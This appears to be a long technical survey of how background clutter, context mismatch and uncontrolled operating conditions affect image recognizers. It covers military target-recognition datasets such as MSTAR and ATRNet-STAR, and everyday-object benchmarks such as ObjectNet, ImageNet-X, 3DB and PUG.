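The networks DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE learned their features without labels. To get distances from them, the researchers added a final layer and trained it to classify ImageNet images. Accuracy fell steadily as distance grew only when the distance came from layers trained for that task. If a tester had put "mismatch between target and setting" in a plan and measured it with a dictionary, they would have found a U-shaped curve and might have concluded that very strange settings are fairly safe. Nobody could have named the right axis in advance from knowledge of the scenes alone.

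Testers could still measure the distance afterward, since public classifiers provide the weights. But an empty stretch of desert has no removed object, so there is no class to measure from. Testers could instead run a classifier on the empty ground and use the class it returns. Nobody seems to have tried this for military vehicles, and a distant tank is far smaller in the image than the objects in ImageNet-OOC1k.

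### Detectors in unlikely settings

*ContextShift*, which also moved and rotated objects, tested how five detectors responded to new backgrounds. Its measure of compatibility is one that a tester could name, because it depends on how often an object class and a type of scene appear together. If P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene and P(o,s) the share with both, then

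compatibility = log[P(o,s) / (P(o) P(s))] / −log P(o,s)

The compatibility of an object and a scene is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never do. For example, if 1 percent of images contain a tank, 2 percent show a desert and 0.5 percent show both, the compatibility is 0.61. The researchers calculated it for everyday objects by running a detector on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of places.

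Placing single objects on new natural backgrounds increased misses by 90 to 227 percent. Those figures overstate the effect of compatibility between object and background, because the swap itself evidently caused much of the increase. When the researchers sorted the backgrounds by the spelling of their names, which has nothing to do with the scene, misses were still 40 to 126 percent higher than in the original photographs. False alarms fell, but the researchers had deliberately chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects.

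Unaltered MS-COCO photographs give a better idea of the effect's size. The researchers divided about 36,000 objects into five equal groups by compatibility. Compared with the middle group, the detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least compatible group and 8 to 23 percent more in the most compatible group. Because the photographs were not edited, the groups may also differ in how large or hidden the objects are.

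The best results in *ContextShift* came at middling compatibility, whereas accuracy on ImageNet-OOC1k was highest for the closest matches. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but "mismatch" clearly isn't a single quantity like range. A tester who assumed that performance falls steadily from typical to odd settings would get the *ContextShift* results wrong at one end.

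In most of these misses, the detector produced no usable box at any confidence, so lowering the cutoff recovered only some of the lost objects. Small objects were especially vulnerable. On backgrounds of blurry noise, the share of objects with any matching box fell by 8 percent overall and by 22 percent for those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which include the drone's tank at 2 km.

Training can reduce the problem. Adding about 11,000 edited images to a YOLO detector's training set cut its misses on ordinary photographs by 9 to 21 percent, depending on the type of edit. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports a similar benefit for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects described in words. Their performance dropped substantially when only the background changed, but much less after training that encouraged consistent results across backgrounds. A measured background effect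 can change with retraining, as can a threshold for image quality.

### Two sunny fields

The case closest to the drone's is in *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (Quigley, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a drone built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to chase other drones. The team trained a YOLOv2 detector on video from Fort Devens, Massachusetts, and held the final test flight at Gardner Airport in the same state. Their documentation describes both sites as a sunny, grassy field surrounded by forest, so a test plan with factors for terrain, weather and target type would have put them in the same cell.

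The detector found 82 percent of the drones in the validation images, with an average precision of 0.82, but only 21 percent on the test flight, with an average precision of 0.12. The airport also had sandy patches, tarmac and a chain-link fence, and the team noticed that the detector did badly when the target was over sand. They concluded that it had overfitted to sunny grass.

It is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the sand, because the test was a single flight of five and a half minutes and the team didn't hold range, season or camera constant. The validation images may also have closely resembled the training video, which would make 0.82 an overestimate. Still, the case shows that a detector can do well and then fail almost completely under one plausible set of factor levels.

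The causes of other aerial results are also hard to separate. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors tested on datasets they had not trained on averaged an mAP of 0.705 on one dataset and 0.027 on another, but the cameras differed too. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports similarly large differences between aerial datasets and attributes much of the trouble to the overhead view, which hides the car wheels and building fronts that the models learned to recognize. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that accuracy falls when detectors are used in new regions, and that existing benchmarks cannot separate the reasons.

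### What "terrain: desert" leaves out

The level "desert" narrows down the background by ruling out snow and dense forest and making some colors much more likely than others. But it doesn't specify whether tanks usually appeared in deserts in the detector's training images. A tank in a desert would be typical for a detector trained on footage from Iraq but unusual for one trained on footage from Germany. Testers can find this out by asking the developers how many training images show tanks in each terrain.

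The label also omits how much the vehicle looks like the ground beside it. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) shows two typical failures with camouflaged animals. In one, a ghost pipefish had the same texture as the rock next to it, and the software marked some of the rock as part of the fish. In the other, the software marked a striped object with strong colors and missed the real target.

Camouflage depends on both the target and the background, so neither "tank" nor "desert" can describe it alone. Sand-colored paint hides a tank on sand but exposes it in a forest. If a detector's training images showed tanks in the desert, the familiar surroundings can help it detect them there, even as the paint makes the hull harder to separate from the sand. The detector's average for the tank-and-desert cell combines both effects, and their balance can change from one patch of ground to the next.

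Testers can measure this variation without pasting anything by parking the same tank on bare sand, in scrub, on a road and beside a building, all within one desert and one hour, and flying the same passes over each spot. This would keep the named factors fixed and avoid cut edges that could affect the detector. Testers should use several patches of each kind, since two patches of scrub may differ from each other as much as scrub differs from sand.

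## Operating conditions in military target recognition

Engineers were writing software to find and classify military vehicles, a task called *automatic target recognition* (ATR), long before modern neural networks. They too had to decide which conditions to vary in a test. In *Performance Considerations In Automatic Target Recognition Systems For Infrared Images*, Benning (1983) gave five reasons why recognition wasn't yet good enough for a fully autonomous system: too few pixels on the target, random thermal signatures, unsuitable training data, unknown aspect angle (the direction from which the sensor sees the vehicle), and errors in separating the target's pixels from the background.

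Testers can directly control the range and the angle at which the vehicle is parked. The vehicle's thermal signature, its pattern of warm and cool areas, is harder to control. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) explains that a vehicle's appearance changes with the season and time of day, and with whether it is moving, has just fired its gun or is wet from rain. Unsuitable training data is a different kind of problem because it is a property of the recognizer, not the test site.

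The field later organized such lists under the name *operating conditions*. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines these as all factors that might affect how well a recognizer performs, and sorts them into five groups:

- the target, including damage and *articulation* (the position of movable parts, such as a turret)
- the sensor, including its type, spectral band and viewing angle
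- the environment, including background, clutter and atmosphere
- the recognizer, including its settings and its assumptions about how common targets are
- interactions between target and surroundings, such as a tank parked against a tree line

The chapter treats operating conditions as the independent variables of a designed experiment and uses "bin" to mean a cell. The drone's plan has three factors for the environment (terrain, weather and time of day), but only one for the target and none for the recognizer or for interactions.

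Testers can't use a definition that includes everything that might matter to decide what to leave out. Ratches writes that government evaluators and industrial developers usually disagree about which conditions to sample. Scoring rules also affect the result. According to the textbook chapter, evaluators may not penalize a recognizer for missing targets that are mostly hidden or covered by camouflage netting, so its detection probability can be high because the hardest targets didn't count.

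### The MSTAR radar collection

The best-known public test of operating conditions uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends radar pulses as it flies and combines the echoes from many positions into one detailed image. This works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses don't reach. The speckled ground around it is called clutter.

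In the 1990s, an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories collected the images for MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force. The images have a resolution of about 0.3 meters and show each vehicle from almost every compass direction, in steps of about one degree. Most researchers use ten classes: two tanks, four lighter armored vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

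The standard test varies the *depression angle*, the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal. Recognizers train on images taken at 17 degrees and classify images taken at 15 degrees. This is a very small change. On flat ground, a tank 2.4 meters high casts a radar shadow 7.9 meters long at 17 degrees and 9.0 meters long at 15 degrees.

The vehicles hardly change either. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists their serial numbers. In one common form of the test, each class consists of a single vehicle, which appears in both the training and the test images. The class "T-62", for example, contains only the T-62 with serial number A51. Another form adds two more vehicles each for the BMP-2 and the T-72.

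Scores on the standard test have been close to perfect for years. In a survey of published methods, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, found an average accuracy of 99.1 percent with one vehicle per class and 96.5 percent with the additional vehicles. Neural networks did only slightly better than the main classical method, sparse representation, which rebuilds a new image from a few stored ones and picks the class that fits best. The networks' lead was 0.7 points on the easier form and about 4 points on the harder one. Two recent networks both scored 99.1 percent for Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

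### The extended tests

MSTAR's planners knew that the standard test was easy, so they also defined *extended operating conditions*. These include larger changes in depression angle, turned turrets, different equipment, other versions of the same vehicle, and partly hidden targets. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) warned in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that these conditions can have a "profound impact" on a target's radar signature.

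In the usual test of depression angle, recognizers train on images of three vehicles at 17 degrees and classify the same vehicles at 30 and 45 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report average accuracies of 98 percent at 30 degrees and 76 percent at 45, mostly for classical methods. Individual methods ranged from 36 to 92 percent at 45 degrees. The tank's shadow would shrink to 4.2 meters at 30 degrees and 2.4 meters at 45, and different surfaces of the vehicle would reflect the pulses back to the radar.

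*Collaborative Learning* gives more recent results for networks, although part of the training data was deliberately mislabelled to test how well networks learn despite wrong labels. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, an ordinary network scored 86 percent on the standard test and 91 percent at 30 degrees. The 30-degree test was supposed to be harder, and its score was probably higher because it had four classes instead of ten. The researchers' own method scored 99.7 percent at 30 degrees.

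The version test reveals more about target type as a factor. Networks trained on one BMP-2 and classified two others. With 30 percent of the training labels wrong, the ordinary network recognized 76 percent of the images of one unfamiliar BMP-2 but only 49 percent of the other. The researchers' method recognized 81 and 66 percent. Correct labels would presumably have raised all four numbers. A test plan would record both vehicles as "BMP-2", even though both methods recognized one more often than the other. Versions can differ in details such as side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). Worrell, Parker and Bryant had already found that radar signatures varied considerably within some vehicle types.

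Researchers have also created their own tests by altering the images. Most methods in the 2020 survey still scored about 95 percent as the resolution worsened from 0.3 to 0.7 meters. But in *ProSR* (2026), a network trained only on full-resolution images scored 98 percent on such images and 24 percent on low-resolution ones. When software sharpened the low-resolution images before the network processed them, the score rose to 88 percent. Resolution is an important factor, but its effect depends on the size of the change and on the network's training images.

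### Recognizing vehicles from the grass

None of these tests varies the ground under the vehicle. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods got high scores on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the correct class more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

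Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern network pretrained on photographs. Each MSTAR image was 128 pixels on a side, and Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A ConvNeXt trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time. Even with a frame only 8 pixels wide, a small network trained from scratch scored 40 percent.

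The vehicle alone is also enough to identify the class. When Shaya kept only the central 64 by 64 pixels, ConvNeXt scored 98.5 percent. This helps explain why Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that methods using tightly cropped images did about as well as those using whole images on MSTAR's easier standard test. They concluded that the background had less influence there, but if a network can identify the class from either the vehicle or the clutter, its score doesn't show which it uses when it receives both.

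Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images, then tested it on images with parts removed. Shaya reports that accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent without the clutter and to 27 percent without the target. The network evidently depended on both, although it had also never trained on images with blank areas.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing a reward among players who cooperate. Here the players are the target (T), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C). Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only certain regions, with faint noise in place of the others. The clutter's contribution is

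φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

where v(∅) is the score when noise replaces all three. Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to some set of regions, and the weights average these gains over every order in which the three regions could be added.

Clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution in the eight networks tested. The share was highest in a small version of ConvNeXt, where clutter contributed 50 percent and the target only 27 percent. That network also had the highest accuracy on the standard test, 98.2 percent, so choosing a recognizer by that score would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter.

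Li and colleagues found two clues in the clutter. The first is the *signal-to-clutter ratio*, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the ground:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(average target brightness / average clutter brightness)

The ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differed between classes but was similar in the training and test images of each class, so networks could use it to identify the class. The researchers removed this clue by brightening or dimming the clutter until every target was about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as its surroundings. The clutter's contribution fell, but large networks still relied on it, which suggests that they had also learned the clutter's texture.

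All the scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. A test plan could reasonably use "grassland" as a level, but this would omit the differences that let a network identify a vehicle from the background alone.

### Why more images would not have helped

MSTAR has thousands of images covering almost every direction, and accuracy on its standard test is close to 100 percent. If a tester analyzed it as a designed experiment with vehicle type, depression angle and aspect angle as the three factors, they would find hardly any within-cell variation and so have no reason to suspect an unnamed factor.

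Because the patch of ground changes only when the vehicle does, no analysis can separate the effect of the vehicle from that of its patch. A fractional factorial design has the same limitation. Doubling the number of images or adding every interaction to the equation would not solve the problem.

The likely explanation is that each vehicle stayed in one place while the aircraft flew past at both depression angles, so the training and test images show the same ground. Liu and colleagues say that most of the public images come from a single location, but Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the clutter effect are not public. MSTAR's evaluators considered whether test data were independent of training data, and *MSTAR evaluation* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists a better understanding of this among the program's results.

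If ten vehicles each stay on their own patch of grass, the collection covers only ten of the 100 possible pairs of vehicle and patch. Moving the vehicles once between the training and test flights would have exposed the problem by making the clutter useless as a clue. Geng and colleagues did something similar in software by swapping the clutter in the test images, and Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

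### A newer collection with five scenes

Liu and colleagues released the ATRNet-STAR collection in 2025 to replace MSTAR. It shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Its standard test divides the images at random, so the same scenes appear in training and testing. Another official test trains recognizers on sandstone and bare soil and tests them in a factory area, a town and woodland.

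Shaya trained ConvNeXt separately on whole images, on images without the vehicle and on images of the vehicle alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

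More scenes didn't remove the clutter clue, as the second row shows. In new scenes, the background lowered accuracy, which rose by 8 points when the network was given only the vehicle. Mismatched backgrounds in photographs have a similar effect to the one seen here in radar images.

Background reliance explains only part of the failure, however. Accuracy on whole images was 96.8 percent in the training scenes and 74 points lower in the new ones, and hiding the background recovered only 8 of those points. The "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels on a side, while the median vehicle's box was 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical square still showed ground or shadow. Trees and buildings may also have hidden parts of some vehicles. The training scenes were simple and the new ones cluttered, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliar ground from the effect of clutter.

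Pretraining on radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, 6 points more than ConvNeXt. It scored only 16.8 percent on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes.

Shaya also measured the effect of depression angle, using the same number of training images each time. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. These accuracies are far below MSTAR's 98 percent for a 13-degree change, but telling 40 vehicles apart is much harder than telling three apart. Accuracy also varied between pairs of angles with the same gap. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, while one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42 percent at 60 degrees.

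Testers need to know which angles a network was trained on, because accuracy can drop between them. One network trained on images from 15 and 60 degrees scored about 73 percent on held-out images from those two angles, but 58 percent at 30 degrees and 57 percent at 45. Interpolating from the results at 15 and 60 degrees would have overestimated its accuracy at the angles in between.

Gaps in the training data can also affect some vehicles much more than others. In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognized 69 percent of the images of the 30 types but only 9 percent of the images of the other ten. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy had been 22 percent. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as evidence for one of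 the 30 types it had seen at that angle. An army that had photographed a new enemy vehicle from only one angle could have the same problem, and average accuracy over all types would largely hide it.

### What outsiders can learn about military systems

There is little public evidence about recognizers in military service. Ratches, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in 2011 that their reliability was "generally not acceptable for all but a few situations", though he added that this was hard to substantiate without classified literature. His judgment predates modern networks, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

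In a later industry study, *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*, Rodger, Connor and Robertson (2016) trained a network on about 10,000 thermal images from a camera made by the defense company Thales. The network sorted 1,000 other images from the same collection into six classes, such as people, land vehicles and helicopters, with 97.7 percent accuracy. But it had trouble with distant targets, which covered few pixels, and the researchers added a seventh class, "long range target", that marked them as present without identifying them. Too few pixels on target was also the first problem on Benning's list.

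Secrecy limits what outside researchers can check. Ratches explains that military infrared images and the details of the sensors that took them are typically classified, so university researchers have had to develop methods using images of civilian vehicles on American highways. Extrapolating from these images to a battlefield is extremely difficult. Simulated images are not an adequate substitute either. In the tests Ratches describes, they gave realistic detection probabilities but unrealistic false alarm rates, possibly because the objects that resembled targets in the simulated backgrounds differed from those in real ones.

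A classified recognizer may be much better than the public results suggest, since military laboratories can collect images of real targets at many sites. It may also have learned to recognize the ground at those sites. We can't tell from public data which is true of any particular system. Shaya's two checks, training once with the vehicle removed and once with only the vehicle visible, would help determine this. A military laboratory could publish the resulting percentages without releasing any images.

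## Image collections that vary named factors under control

Several collections of everyday objects show each kind of object in many settings and poses, with those conditions recorded for every image, whereas MSTAR probably shows each vehicle on a single patch of grass. The everyday-object collections come closest to a direct test of how much a few named factors explain. Researchers have used them mainly to test classifiers, so the results won't transfer exactly to a detector.

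### Household objects in assigned poses

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) describes 50,000 photographs that online workers took in their own homes. An app named an object, such as a chair, and randomly assigned it one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles (top, side or 45 degrees). The app drew a box with two labelled faces, such as "front" and "top", over the camera's view, and the worker turned the object to match. It showed no picture of the object, because a picture might have influenced which chair the worker chose. Most objects ended up within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. The researchers checked every photograph and discarded nearly half, including many that showed a screen instead of a real object.

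The collection covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on these 113 classes. The networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95 percent.

The researchers then examined how each factor affected one of the networks, ResNet-152, which recognized 29 percent of the objects. Its accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. When they kept only the better settings, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. This looks like strong evidence that these three factors account for most of the drop.

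The researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which makes the result weaker than it looks. A class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. Even if the network's true accuracy were 29 percent in every room, its measured accuracy in the best and worst of the four rooms would differ by about 15 points on average by chance. The same calculation gives about 11 points for the three camera angles. These figures are slightly too high because accuracy varies between classes, but chance could produce much of the reported gaps. With 50 rotations, there are only about three images per class and rotation, so choosing the best rotations afterward could inflate accuracy even more. Choosing the best settings on half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half would have avoided the problem.

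Barbu and colleagues don't report what share of the errors the factors explain, or whether room, rotation and camera angle interact, but the accuracy gaps between the best and worst settings allow a rough upper estimate of each factor's share. If half of the images had the best setting and half the worst, the room and the camera angle would each explain under 3 percent of the variance in hits and misses, and rotation about 5 percent. The kind of object mattered more. ResNet-152 recognized 60 to 80 percent of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5 percent of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

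Retraining the network's last layer on 8 ObjectNet images per class raised accuracy only from 29 to 39 percent, and using 64 images per class raised it to 50 percent. On 11 other collections, 8 images per class added about 37 points. ObjectNet's photographs therefore differ from ImageNet's in more than a general style that a network can learn from a few examples.

### A box around the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had received whole scenes, often with several objects, whereas ImageNet photographs typically show a single object. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxes alone. The networks scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27 to 70 percent.

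The improvement over the published figures was only about 10 to 15 points, because Borji's networks had scored lower than the original ones on whole photographs. Why they scored lower is unclear, since the original code was not available. Borji estimated that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published score, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), repeats that estimate.

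Cropping an image to a box around the object removes clutter and makes the object larger in the network's input. ObjectNet's list of factors included neither clutter nor object size. Its background factor was the room, so a "kitchen" could be an empty counter or a full sink, and the workers decided where to put the object and how much else was in view. Yet cropping changed accuracy by more than the gap between the best and worst settings of any of the three controlled factors.

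Some of the remaining errors may come from the images or their labels rather than the networks. Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by a hand, and photographs in which people could hardly recognize the object.

### Later scores on ObjectNet

Newer networks have closed much of the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by training a simple classifier on each network's features, using only ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

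| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 54.5 |

The three best networks score 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, while Barbu and colleagues compared only the classes that the two datasets share. Those classes were slightly harder, so a like-for-like gap would probably be a little smaller. A good ImageNet score does not guarantee a good ObjectNet score. Web-DINO and Franca are 1 point apart on ImageNet but 15 points apart on ObjectNet.

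*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports mean recall of 91 percent on ObjectNet and 96 percent on ImageNet for a version of the network MetaCLIP. Mean recall seems to be a more lenient measure here than ordinary accuracy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with accuracy scores.

These scores are all totals, so they don't show whether rotation or clutter still causes errors. They do show that the size of the original drop depended on the networks of 2012 to 2018 and their training.

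### Recording the factors afterward

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, left the photographs as they were and had people record the factors. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class. They then marked which of 16 factors differed:

- the object's pose, color, shape, texture, pattern or subcategory (for example, a minivan among cars)
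- its size in the image, either smaller or larger
- the lighting, either brighter or darker
- a partial view, an object in the way, a person in the way, or several prominent objects
- the background or the style of the image (for example, a sketch)

The "typical" images were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Most images were marked with several factors, so the researchers used language software to find the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation and treated it as the main factor.

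To check whether the list was complete, they also asked annotators to sum up the main difference in one word of their own. The 20 most common words, such as "close-up" and "grass", each fitted one of the 16 factors. This is good evidence that the list covers what people notice, though it can't show that the list covers everything that affects a network.

To compare factors, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated an *error ratio*:

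error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images) = P(factor | error) / P(factor)

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means that the factor is as common among the errors as among all images. For a vision transformer with 84 percent accuracy, texture, occlusion and subcategory had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11, so its error rate on images with each factor was about 33 percent, compared with 16 percent over all images.

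A factor with a high error ratio can still explain few errors if few images have it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues don't report the share of errors that each factor explains, but their counts allow an estimate. Texture was the main factor in 283 images, subcategory in 586 and an object blocking the view in 80, together 1.9 percent of the collection. At an error ratio of 2.1, these images would account for about 4 percent of the transformer's errors. The three factors would explain less than half a percent of the variance in whether the transformer's answer is right.

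The effects of the factors also depend on the kind of object. The transformer had trouble with occlusion when classifying vessels and snakes, but not household goods or clothing. With dogs, it had more trouble with pictures containing several objects and with differences between breeds, and little trouble with unusual poses.

The researchers examined about 2,200 networks and found that most had similar weaknesses, regardless of design. Changes in training had side effects. Randomly altering the colors of training images made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to color and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Retraining a detector to handle dusk could therefore change how it handles a turned vehicle, so testers should rerun all the cells after retraining, not only those at dusk.

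### Why pose and background seem harmless

Annotators marked pose on 80 percent of the images and background on 71 percent, yet the networks seemed to handle both well. This is partly because the share of errors with a factor can't exceed 100 percent, so a factor present in 80 percent of images can't have an error ratio above 1/0.8 = 1.25. Annotators marked texture on under 2 percent of the images, so its limit is above 50, too high to matter in practice.

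Picking a main factor removes this ceiling, but images assigned to one factor often differ in others too. Pose was the main factor in 15,031 images. Annotators had also marked 71 percent of the other 34,969 as differing in pose, so comparing the two groups mostly means comparing unusual poses with other unusual poses. The corresponding figure for background is 59 percent. The marks are also yes-or-no, so a chair turned slightly and a chair lying upside down both count as a different pose.

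This is compatible with the background-swapping experiments, in which accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. In ImageNet's own photographs, a duck's background might differ from the typical ones only because it shows another lake. Annotators would also mark "background" for a duck in a parking garage, but there are probably far more lakes. ImageNet-X measures how errors vary across backgrounds that mostly suit the object. The swaps measure what happens when the background doesn't suit it, which is what an army has to worry about when it moves its drone to a new region.

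Errors in ImageNet's labels complicate the results further. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original labels against new ones made by other researchers. The original labels were least accurate for the factors on which the best networks scored worst. If a photograph of one dog breed is labelled as another, a network that recognizes the breed correctly is marked wrong. Some of the networks' apparent sensitivity to subcategory and texture may therefore come from annotators' mistakes.

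### Rendered scenes

Software that renders scenes from 3D models can set each factor exactly, whereas photographers can't control everything in a room. In an early example, *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) varied the position, size and rotation of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, both singly and in combination. Rotation in depth, which turns a different side of the object toward the camera, was by far the hardest for people and for two networks. Size came next, then rotation within the picture, then position. Any such ranking depends on the range chosen for each factor. At the hardest setting, objects turned by up to 90 degrees and changed in size by up to 60 percent. With a narrower range of rotation, size might have been the hardest.

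*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that places 3D objects in hundreds of different surroundings and runs a network on the resulting images. In a test of a ResNet-18 on 16 kinds of object, average accuracy in front of a gray pier was one fifth of that in a factory yard. Background and size also interacted. The network nearly always recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but failed to in one sunlit mountain scene. An equation with only main effects would not have predicted this failure.

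The next experiment placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The network was most accurate with skies, fields and mountains, and least accurate indoors and in cities. Mugs belong indoors, so an unfamiliar combination of object and background can't explain the poor indoor results. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, which suggests that clutter was the cause. In ImageNet-OOC1k, by contrast, accuracy fell as the mismatch between object and background grew. Both clutter and mismatch probably matter, and labeling a background "indoors" or "desert" doesn't measure either one.

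The mug's contents also affected accuracy, though they were not among the named factors. Accuracy dropped when the camera could see inside the mug, and the researchers suspected that the network relied on seeing coffee there. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, from viewpoints that showed the inside. The network gave the same prediction for every mixture from only 21 percent of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water shifted its predictions toward "bucket" and "cup", and more milk toward "pill bottle". The test took less than a day once someone had thought of it.

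In any rendered test, the renderer uses defaults for everything the tester doesn't specify, so the mug stays empty, the paint stays clean and every shrub looks alike. Rendered images from one cell will therefore usually vary less than real ones, and the named factors will seem to explain more of the errors than they would in the field. Leclerc and colleagues don't report what share of the errors their factors explain, but any such share would apply only to rendered images.

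To test whether the results held in reality, the researchers recreated rendered scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had not, then photographed the real object in the same position. The network's result on the photograph, correct or incorrect, matched its result on the rendering in 85 percent of cases. This is impressive, since a simulation unrelated to reality would have matched half the time given the even split. But the test was close to a best case because the researchers had 3D models of both the room and the objects. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to render, and it may be lower for tanks for the same reason.

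Average accuracy carried over less well from renderings to photographs. On a plain white background in an easy pose, the network recognized 17.5 percent of the rendered bowls and 13.4 percent of the rendered mugs, compared with 84 and 42 percent in ImageNet photographs. For lemons, it recognized 100 percent of the renderings and 76 percent of the photographs. A simulation like this is useful for finding failures to check in the field, but it shouldn't supply the detection probabilities in a test report.

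### All combinations or one factor at a time

*PUG* (2023) describes several image collections that researchers at Meta rendered with the Unreal video game engine. One of them, PUG: Animals, is a full factorial design, with one image for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera directions, or 215,040 images in total. The number of combinations limits tests on a real range, but it hardly matters here because rendering all the images took about an hour on 64 graphics processors.

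An analyst could estimate every two-way interaction from these images, but *PUG* reports neither these estimates nor any share of variance explained. The researchers instead trained a ResNet-50 on some levels of a factor and tested it on the others. A network trained on 50 backgrounds recognized 80 percent of the animals on the other 14, compared with over 99 percent on its training images. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the rest was much lower. Size affected accuracy less, and a network trained on medium-sized animals also did well on small and large ones. New sizes tend to resemble familiar ones because sizes lie on a scale, whereas backgrounds have no such order, so a network can fail on a new background even after training on 50 others.

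Another collection, PUG: ImageNet, changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at a default, so it can't be used to estimate interactions between factors. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 11 networks tested.

| Network | ImageNet photos | Object turned left or right | Object tipped forward or back | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
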